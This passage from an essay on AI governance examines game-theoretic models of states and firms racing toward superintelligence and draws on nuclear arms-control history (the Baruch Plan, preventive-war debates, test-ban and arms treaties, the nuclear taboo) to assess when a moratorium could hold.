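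Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about the output of Soviet missile factories, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the idea that a state hurries when it wrongly thinks it is behind, but the danger came from building more missiles, not from skipping precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap between rivals, so the history illustrates the model without testing it.

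### Races that last more than one round

In these early models each side chooses once, so it cannot respond to a rival's conduct. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The further the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing without limit is unstable, and the firms can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

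In one of their examples, with intermediate risk, two equal firms that have not yet outrun safety research each get a payoff of 0.40 if both keep to its pace and 0.34 if both race. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing down than by racing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to its pace gives up less growth. If the firms start late, when AI is already far ahead of what researchers can make safe, waiting for safety research to catch up means giving up too much growth, and both firms carry on.

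Secrecy is also a problem because a firm that can hide its best internal models for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly contrary result because they studied a different kind of information. Learning how strong a rival is can tempt a government to cut corners, while learning quickly that a rival has broken a promise deters cheating. Inspectors who count chips would reveal both kinds of information. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms that care only about profit, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

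*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 2 (a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2). If either country accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount. If that amount is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, but if it is above 2, the game is a stag hunt, in which careful development can last if each country expects it of the other.

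In the repeated version, each round carries a chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose a country would gain a net 1 by accelerating if AGI arrived in the current round. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, careful development is worthwhile if its ordinary returns exceed those from acceleration by about 0.11. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be 1. Repetition therefore does less to encourage restraint as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that careful development earns more in the meantime, since companies that release better models sooner tend to attract more customers.

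In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. In Root's simplest game, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the contest worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

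However, rivals have a reason to cooperate only if the danger they share is large enough. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always act safely expect 59 points each. Two who always cut corners would expect 68 each if there were no risk of losing everything. If that risk is below about 13 per cent, both do better by cutting corners. This is the deadlock that Oye told observers to look for first. Above that level, both would do better if both acted safely, although cutting corners still earns more points in every round.

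### Four situations

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on five quantities.

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1, losing the race is worth nothing.
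- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states, so each gets −*C* in a catastrophe.
- Technological uncertainty determines how often luck overcomes a lead.
- The risk from racing is 15 per cent if the winner raced, and zero if the winner paused.

The most important change from Armstrong and colleagues' model is that *C* can make a disaster many times worse than losing to a hated rival, whereas in their model it is never worse. This is why a frightened but selfish government can prefer a pause here.

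If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/uncertainty)). A state that races while its rival pauses is more likely to win, and its chance rises from 50 to 82 per cent when the two are level and uncertainty is 0.1. Roussel and colleagues compare the expected payoffs and find four situations.

| Situation | What self-interest recommends | When it tends to arise |
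|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | *C* is very high |
| Preemption | Both race | *C* is low compared with the fear of a rival's victory, especially if the states are level |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | *C* is high enough to make a joint pause attractive, but not to make pausing alone worthwhile |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | One state has a clear lead and *C* is moderate |

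Under their formulas, two evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1 both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those limits, lack of trust is the obstacle to pausing. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less tempting when luck may decide the winner anyway.

Subversion occurs, for example, when the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, *W* is 1 and *C* is 2. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, which is worth the risk of catastrophe to it. The frontrunner still does better to pause, since it will probably win anyway and racing would only add to the danger. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a leader can give up some of its lead to work on safety, but it also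 shows how doing so could tempt the state behind to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models the same problem, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Subversion may therefore be a danger mostly between very hostile states.

When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but without any risk. Under a moratorium as campaigners usually mean it, nobody would win while it lasted, so a government would compare racing with today's balance of power rather than with an even chance of victory. Roussel and colleagues describe technological uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations it affects only who builds it first.

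### A simplified example

The following simplified example uses the same payoffs but removes luck and the capability gap between the two states. A state that races always beats one that pauses. Each racer adds an independent 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses adds none.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely and an expected payoff of 1 − *W*/2. A state that races alone wins but may lose control, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Its pausing rival expects 0.85(1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent, and each expects 0.7225(1 − *W*/2) − 0.2775*C*.

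Racing against a pausing rival turns an even chance of winning into a certainty, a gain worth *W*/2, but adds a 15 per cent risk of getting −*C* instead of 1. Pausing is therefore better when 0.15(1 + *C*) is more than *W*/2, or when *C* exceeds *W*/0.3 − 1. By the same comparison, pausing is better against a rival that is already racing when *C* exceeds about 3.83*W* − 1.

These two thresholds are 2.33 and 2.83 when *W* is 1, and 1.33 and 1.68 when *W* is 0.7. The table shows one state's expected payoffs when *W* is 1, for one value of *C* below both thresholds, one between them and one above both.

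| Outcome for one state | *C* = 2 | *C* = 2.6 | *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Both race | −0.19 | −0.36 | −0.75 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Mutual restraint |

The games in the first two columns are familiar, but when *C* is 4 each state pauses even if the other races, because a second racer would make catastrophe too likely.

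If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2.33, going from defeat to catastrophe is 2.33 times as bad as going from victory to defeat. Someone who thinks human extinction is thousands of times worse than losing a contest between states would have a *C* far above both thresholds. A leader who regards defeat as the end of the nation, and sees little difference between that and the end of everyone, would have a *C* near zero and would race.

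### How much depends on the 15 per cent

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, allowing for catastrophes short of extinction. But those researchers were forecasting how AI will turn out overall, not how much risk a race adds. If careful development would also be dangerous, the added risk could be much smaller than the total. It could also be larger than 15 per cent if a race led governments to abandon precautions the researchers assumed.

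This choice greatly affects the thresholds. In the simplified example with *W* at 1, an added risk of 5 per cent would raise them to 9 and 9.5, so only a government with an extreme fear of catastrophe would hold back. An added risk of 30 per cent would lower them to 0.67 and 1.17. In the full model, the same figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, although a 15 per cent added risk need not produce a 15 per cent advantage.

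Whether the risks from two racers add up matters just as much. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the decision to let AI systems design their own successors. Suppose each player that does so gains a benefit of 1 but causes an expected harm of 1.5 to each side. If two such projects do twice the harm of one, neither side should start, whatever the other does. But if the second project adds no further harm, a player whose rival has already started has reason to start too. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour's candles would burn the house down anyway, the other gains nothing by going without candles.

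Risks would overlap in this way if either everyone or no one could control superintelligence. The upper threshold in the simplified example would then disappear. However high *C* was, a state sure that its rival would race would do better to race too, because the harm from catastrophe would be the same either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) centers on a similar cancellation effect and finds that it also holds with more than two players. Conitzer thinks the overlap is probably partial. The more the risks overlap, the less governments can rely on fear alone to stop a race, and the more they need assurance that their rivals will not race.

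Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's risk and assume that the race ends when someone wins, though they acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a case in which the loser's precautions matter too. They find that both sides then invest less in safety, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other.

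The assumption of two players is easier to defend for today's leading states than for the future. Roussel and colleagues justify it by how few states have the necessary computing power and talent, but expect that more players would make a pause harder. This is also true in the simplified example. With three equal states, each has only a one in three chance of winning if all pause, so a state gains more by racing alone. When *W* is 1, *C* has to exceed 2.33 with two states, 3.44 with three and 4.33 with five before racing alone is no longer worthwhile. Governments are also not single players, since a president facing an election, or a company that expects its government to rescue it, may see a different *W* and *C* from those of the country as a whole.

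### Where the three schools would change the numbers

Offensive realists assume that *W* is close to 1, while Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive implies a much lower value. If *W* is 0.3, the thresholds in the simplified example fall to 0 and 0.15, so even a modest fear of catastrophe is enough for restraint. The dispute between offensive and defensive realists over racing is largely about *W*, which expresses premise 1 as a number.

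Some models build in the realist conclusion by leaving out the risk of losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, much as Grieco did with relative gains. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which every state spends as little as possible on alignment. Because this measure omits the risk of losing control, a pause can only reduce a state's security. Katzke and Futerman include that risk, which is partly why they see a trust dilemma instead.

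Institutionalists can accept a high *W* and work on information and repetition instead. In the stag hunt with *W* at 1 and *C* at 2.4, pausing is the better choice if a state is at least 85 per cent confident that its rival will pause too. The required confidence falls to 43 per cent with *C* at 2.6 and to 24 per cent with *C* at 2.7. Verification can therefore be less exact when governments fear catastrophe more.

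In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspection. With *W* at 1 and *C* at 2, racing alone beats a joint pause by only 0.05, a twentieth of the value of a safe win. Sanctions that reduced a cheat's payoff by more than that would remove the temptation, if anyone could still impose them on the winner. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain that partly avoids this problem. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so both have a continuing reason to keep the agreement.

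Constructivists would object that all these models treat *W* and *C* as facts about the world, when both depend partly on ideas. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity may be high because the new technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would be dangerous, or because the states are already rivals. They suggest that the United States would probably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A government can also try to change how others see its victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. This would be hard if they were already convinced that it would win and abuse its power, but more promising if they were unsure. If they believed the promise, *W* would be lower for them even though the technology was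 the same.

The two sides can also have different beliefs about *C*. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and list this as a limitation of their model. Suppose that *W* is 1 for both, but American leaders put *C* at 4 and Chinese leaders put it at 2. In the simplified example, the United States would pause and China would race, even though neither had a lead. So if scientists convinced only one government of the danger, the other could end up racing alone.

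## Case studies of nuclear weapons

Writers on AI often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent because scientists foresaw a catastrophe before anyone had built the weapons, and rival great powers wanted them anyway. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments negotiated over the control of atomic energy without agreeing on how dangerous it was. Four parts of the history of nuclear weapons are relevant to the five premises: the failed attempt at international control, the preventive attacks that leaders considered, the arms treaties, and the long period without nuclear attacks.

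### The plan to give up the bomb

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and to negotiate joint control. In June 1945 a committee of scientists led by James Franck warned that bombing Japanese cities without notice would start an arms race and make a later agreement harder. Officials censored the committee's report, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023). But after Hiroshima, international control became American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

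*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the most detailed scheme. Dean Acheson's committee had little hope that an agency with "merely police-like powers" could restrain governments that had only promised not to build bombs. The report instead proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still do safer work, such as running power stations, under licence.

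International ownership would have made inspection much simpler. Any national enrichment plant would have been a clear violation, so inspectors would not have had to determine its purpose (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The authority's plants would also have been spread across many countries, so if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no single power would have had them all.

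President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made its terms tougher. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a different plan.

| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run dangerous work? | The authority, including all mining and refining | The authority, with a larger role for private mining and refining firms | Nobody, since governments would promise not to make or use bombs |
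| When would the United States give up its bombs? | At a later stage, with no date fixed | Once controls and punishments were working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who would punish violators? | No automatic punishment | The United Nations, with no great-power veto | Each country under its own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

The two governments disagreed most fundamentally about which steps should come first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium deposits, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's plan, by contrast, the United States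 would have disarmed before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

Baruch and Wallace also quarrelled over the veto. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech reprinted by Atomic Archive, Baruch warned that a country could seize one of the authority's plants and build a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for a debate that one power could block. Wallace replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

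At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not seem to fear an arms race. Cables from his archive, cited in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a call for international inspection bodies. This was partly a response to criticism, since a Soviet scientific adviser had warned the previous month that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would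 not have given up his own bomb. Truman also refused to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build any, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Realists can explain most of this. The United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI, a US government energy research office. Neither side would accept being weaker during the transition. Liberal institutionalists would add that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed too much of the secretive Soviet state. A better design might have reduced this problem but probably not removed it. Constructivists can point to status, since Stalin saw the bomb as a symbol of industrial might, according to the Center for American Progress. They can also ask why the United States offered to give up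 its monopoly. The shock of Hiroshima and a terrible war had briefly made radical ideas respectable.

The episode gives direct evidence on premise 2, whether governments share a fear of catastrophe. These governments did not, which left an agreement little chance. The evidence on premise 3 is weaker, because nobody tried the inspections. The episode also shows how easily a leading country can overestimate its lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that the contrast between Soviet and American industry was an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. Spies had helped, and so had an official American account of the bomb project that Groves had wanted to publish. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of it in translation.

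### Attacks that leaders considered and rejected

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons, and preventive war still had supporters after the first Soviet test. In 1950, Time's *Background For War* summarised their argument that American superiority would never be greater and that, with a couple of hundred bombs, the Soviet Union could destroy the industrial centres on which American power rested. That August, the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to bring about peace, and the administration disowned the idea.

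The military case for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947. A military committee calculated in 1949 that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun western Europe.

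American forces soon became much stronger. By March 1954, the Strategic Air Command had a plan to send 735 bombers into the Soviet Union from many directions. MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* describes the plan using the notes of a Navy captain who attended a briefing. But the Soviet Union could already retaliate. President Eisenhower's government rejected preventive war in 1954. In 1957, so did the expert committee that produced the Gaither Report, which *Containing the Atom* discusses.

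China was a different case because it had no bomb to hit back with. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following year concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. President Johnson's advisers decided against one in September 1964, a month before China's first test. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, the Soviet Union considered attacks of its own, as Prebeck notes in a study of preventive attack for the US Air Force. A Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react, and the United States made clear it disapproved.

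In the realist explanation, leaders compared the likely losses from war with the danger of waiting. This fits the Chinese case well, because officials expected only a small shift in power and so had little reason to fight. Institutionalism explains less, since no treaty or organisation restrained either superpower. Kennedy did seek Soviet cooperation, but Khrushchev declined. Constructivists can cite the American self-image. Barnard and colleagues thought their country's historical reluctance to start wars of aggression put it at a disadvantage in atomic war. A 1950 policy paper for Truman likewise warned that many Americans would find launching a surprise attack repugnant.

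Moral objections and the likely consequences of an attack both favoured restraint in these cases, so their effects are hard to separate. Later events suggest that the consequences mattered more. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. States have also found sabotage easier to choose than open attack. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges, but the programme recovered.

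The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the most useful part of this history for understanding AI. The United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever built, but it could not impose its will on the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes even came to support international control for a time, after finding that the bomb did not help in negotiations. This is evidence against premise 1, that a technological lead gives a lasting, decisive advantage. The early bombs were scarce and hard to deliver, however, so superintelligence might be different if it could produce many new weapons at once.

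### Limits, satellites and inspectors

The superpowers began to accept limits on their arms only after they could destroy each other. Stalin had used disarmament mainly as propaganda, but Khrushchev's government came to see nuclear war as a danger to communist countries too. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the Soviet warning to China in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis: "The atomic bomb does not respect the class principle." The main agreements that followed relied on increasingly intrusive checks on compliance.

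| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own aircraft, satellites and sensors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Nuclear weapons in states that had not tested one by 1967 | International inspectors who account for nuclear material |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct |
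| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections of bases, and permanent monitors outside one factory in each country |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites |

Nuclear arms negotiators mostly limited what they could check. The 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. SALT I restricted launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. Better algorithms could undermine a limit on AI chips in the same way.

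Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records, take measurements and install cameras and seals. Inspectors treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. The system works best at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret programme while in good standing under the treaty. The IAEA then introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the fifteen or twenty that President Kennedy feared in 1963 could have them by 1975.

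Constructivists emphasise the role of scientists in nuclear arms control. In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the idea of arms control to a group of American physicists and strategists who argued in the late 1950s that enemies could make deterrence safer by jointly limiting some weapons. Several of them advised or joined Kennedy's government, and they spread their ideas to Soviet colleagues, including at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met. The idea that missile defence could be dangerous was especially hard to accept. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it in 1967, arguing that defence saved lives, but five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

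This is good evidence that experts can change how governments understand their interests, but the Soviet Union also had a material reason to sign, because it faced an expensive race in missile defences against a richer rival with better technology. Realists can go further and argue that arms control served the two strongest states. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes it as a tool the superpowers used to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The NPT fits this description well because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons and required the other members to give up the option. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), also think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

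Institutionalists can claim decades of verified limits on nuclear weapons as a success for their theory. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and neither side would have taken the other's word that it had destroyed them. But institutions did not create the willingness to be inspected, since the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

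The recent record of arms control is worse. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after expiry, but New START ended in February 2026 without a binding replacement. Pugwash's *Scientists must step up to avert a nuclear breakout* (2026) describes this as the first time in more than fifty years that the two largest nuclear powers have had no such controls. That month, The Point's *AUKUS, alliances and a world sliding back toward nuclear brinkmanship* (2026) reported concern about President Trump's renewed talk of nuclear testing and accusations against China. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) had noted that the war in Ukraine was leading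 some states to reconsider getting nuclear weapons.

The treaties give fairly strong support to premise 3, that states can verify limits without exposing vital secrets, at least for large objects that inspectors can count. Verification still worked when the treaties collapsed, which happened because governments either no longer wanted the limits or could not agree what to do about a violation. The history gives less support to premise 5, that there is enough time. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the test ban, and another 24 before the superpowers accepted intrusive inspection of their missiles.

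### Eighty years without nuclear use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence is an obvious explanation for restraint between nuclear powers, but it does not explain why they have not used nuclear weapons against opponents that could not retaliate in kind. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint partly to a taboo. Her 2007 book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, compares American decisions about Japan in 1945, the Korean and Vietnam wars, and the 1991 Gulf War.

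Truman's government used the bomb against Japan with little debate about whether such a weapon was acceptable. But minutes of a 1953 meeting during the Korean War record Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. This is the most persuasive part of Tannenwald's evidence, because the leaders complained about a constraint they had not chosen and did not want. In Vietnam, American presidents accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. By 1991, she argues, leaders hardly considered using them against Iraq.

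Practical reasons also favoured restraint in each case. Nuclear use in Korea or Vietnam might have brought in the Soviet Union or China. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would be of little use against a dispersed enemy in Vietnam, while American bases would be good targets for retaliation. In 1991 General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops and learned that seriously damaging a single division spread out in the desert would take many weapons. A leader might also refrain because using the bomb would set a precedent or ruin the country's reputation. *Containing the Atom* combines material and reputational reasons, and describes a "tradition of non-use" that began as strategy. The American official Paul Nitze, for example, called it "asinine" to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan.

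Realists attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation and the limited military usefulness of nuclear weapons. An institutionalist could add that nuclear powers have promised not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that lack them, but those promises came decades after the restraint began. The case gives moderate support to premise 4, that norms change what states want. A norm seems to have made using nuclear weapons more politically damaging, although leaders may have been more concerned about that damage than opposed to using the weapons.

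The norm against possessing nuclear weapons has had much less effect on nuclear-armed states than the taboo against using them. *One Year In* (Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, 2026) counts 99 UN members that had signed or ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 2025. That is about half of all states, well above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. This is a discouraging precedent for a ban on superintelligence, which would stop governments from building it, whereas the nuclear taboo asks them only not to use a weapon.

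### How governments became locked in

Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, builds on Nathan Sears's work on how leaders fail to treat common dangers as their own. Rendall gives two reasons why governments built and kept nuclear weapons even though they endanger everyone.

One difficulty is that people disagreed about the danger when it mattered most. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control in the 1940s, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, armed forces, alliances and defence plans depended on the bomb. Rendall calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about its effects, and hard to remove by the time they do.

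Nuclear deterrence may prevent many wars but lead to one far worse war later. Rendall points out in the study's summary that present citizens and leaders get most of the benefit, while much of the risk falls on other countries and future generations. If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a president would face a risk of about 4 per cent during a four-year term, which may seem tolerable, but the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. Each new president would face the same choice and could again leave the problem to a successor.

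Lewis-Jones offers a more constructivist explanation, in which nuclear weapons have become part of how their owners see themselves, so disarmament threatens a state's identity even when it would make the state safer. In Rendall's account, a self-interested leader with a short term in office would behave the same way without this attachment. Both accounts have to be consistent with large reductions. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, and South Africa dismantled its small arsenal completely. However, the established nuclear powers have not been willing to give up all their weapons.

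Rendall thinks AI could follow a similar path. Keeping AI under control may be a continuing task that can fail at any time, although many people treat superintelligence as a single danger that humanity must survive to be safe. Rendall borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except that the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If each step seems fairly safe, there is always a reason to take another. Rendall and colleagues add that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

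### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where a policy would not transfer, though many critics say the technologies are too different. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, draws attention to past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, is a warning against asking a rival to accept rules that preserve one country's lead.

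Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study technology and defence, argued in 2025 that non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI. In their view, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, with thousands of developers and legitimate uses throughout the economy, and trying to confine it to a few countries would sacrifice many benefits and probably fail. Their objection is strong against controls on AI as a whole but weaker against controls on the largest training runs, which only a handful of organisations can afford.

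AI has no exact equivalent of the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb requires. These materials are difficult to make and give off radiation that inspectors can detect. Advanced chips are the nearest substitute, but they are not radioactive and millions are already in use. Sastry and colleagues, in work that Hatz reviews, add that unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied endlessly. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing in another study Hatz reviews that governments could verify limits on AI about as well as limits on nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and prepared early.

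Large data centres are as visible as many nuclear plants, but satellite images do not show what their computers are doing. A nuclear test shakes the ground or leaves radioactive traces, so other states usually know when a country has conducted one. Governments began to negotiate over nuclear weapons after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, but no comparable event has yet demonstrated a loss of control over AI.

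Private companies would also complicate an AI agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while companies lead AI development and will continue whether or not governments take part. A government could promise to stop its own nuclear programme, but for AI it would also have to regulate firms that might move abroad or lobby against the agreement. However, unlike a secret weapons laboratory, companies have customers, investors and employees who can put pressure on them.

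A state that is already sure it can retaliate gains little from another thousand nuclear warheads, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being valuable.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI could be dangerous to build as well as to use. In one small parallel, physicists at Los Alamos worried before the first nuclear test that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it could not. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reports that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, later said he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded three in a million. The paper questions whether anyone could have calculated such a figure, but the physicists could at least use well-understood physical laws to rule out the disaster. Nobody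 can do the same for superintelligence, and many AI researchers put the risk thousands of times higher than Compton's limit.

The risk of losing control of an AI weakens both the nuclear taboo and deterrence as models for AI. A state can own nuclear weapons for decades and choose never to fire them, but a government that builds an uncontrollable AI may not get to make a separate decision about its use. Fear of retaliation can restrain a nuclear state because the threat it poses to others comes mainly from its leaders' choices, but retaliation cannot deter an accident. However, the shared danger could make it easier for states to reach agreement.

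Nuclear history shows that hostile states can inspect each other's missiles and that a country with a nuclear monopoly can fail to dominate its rival. It cannot show how often such things would happen with other technologies, because it covers only one technology and the same few governments made most of the decisions. The episodes are also not independent, since the failure of international control in 1946 led to the arms race that later treaties tried to limit. Stalin's death may have changed Soviet policy more than any institution did.

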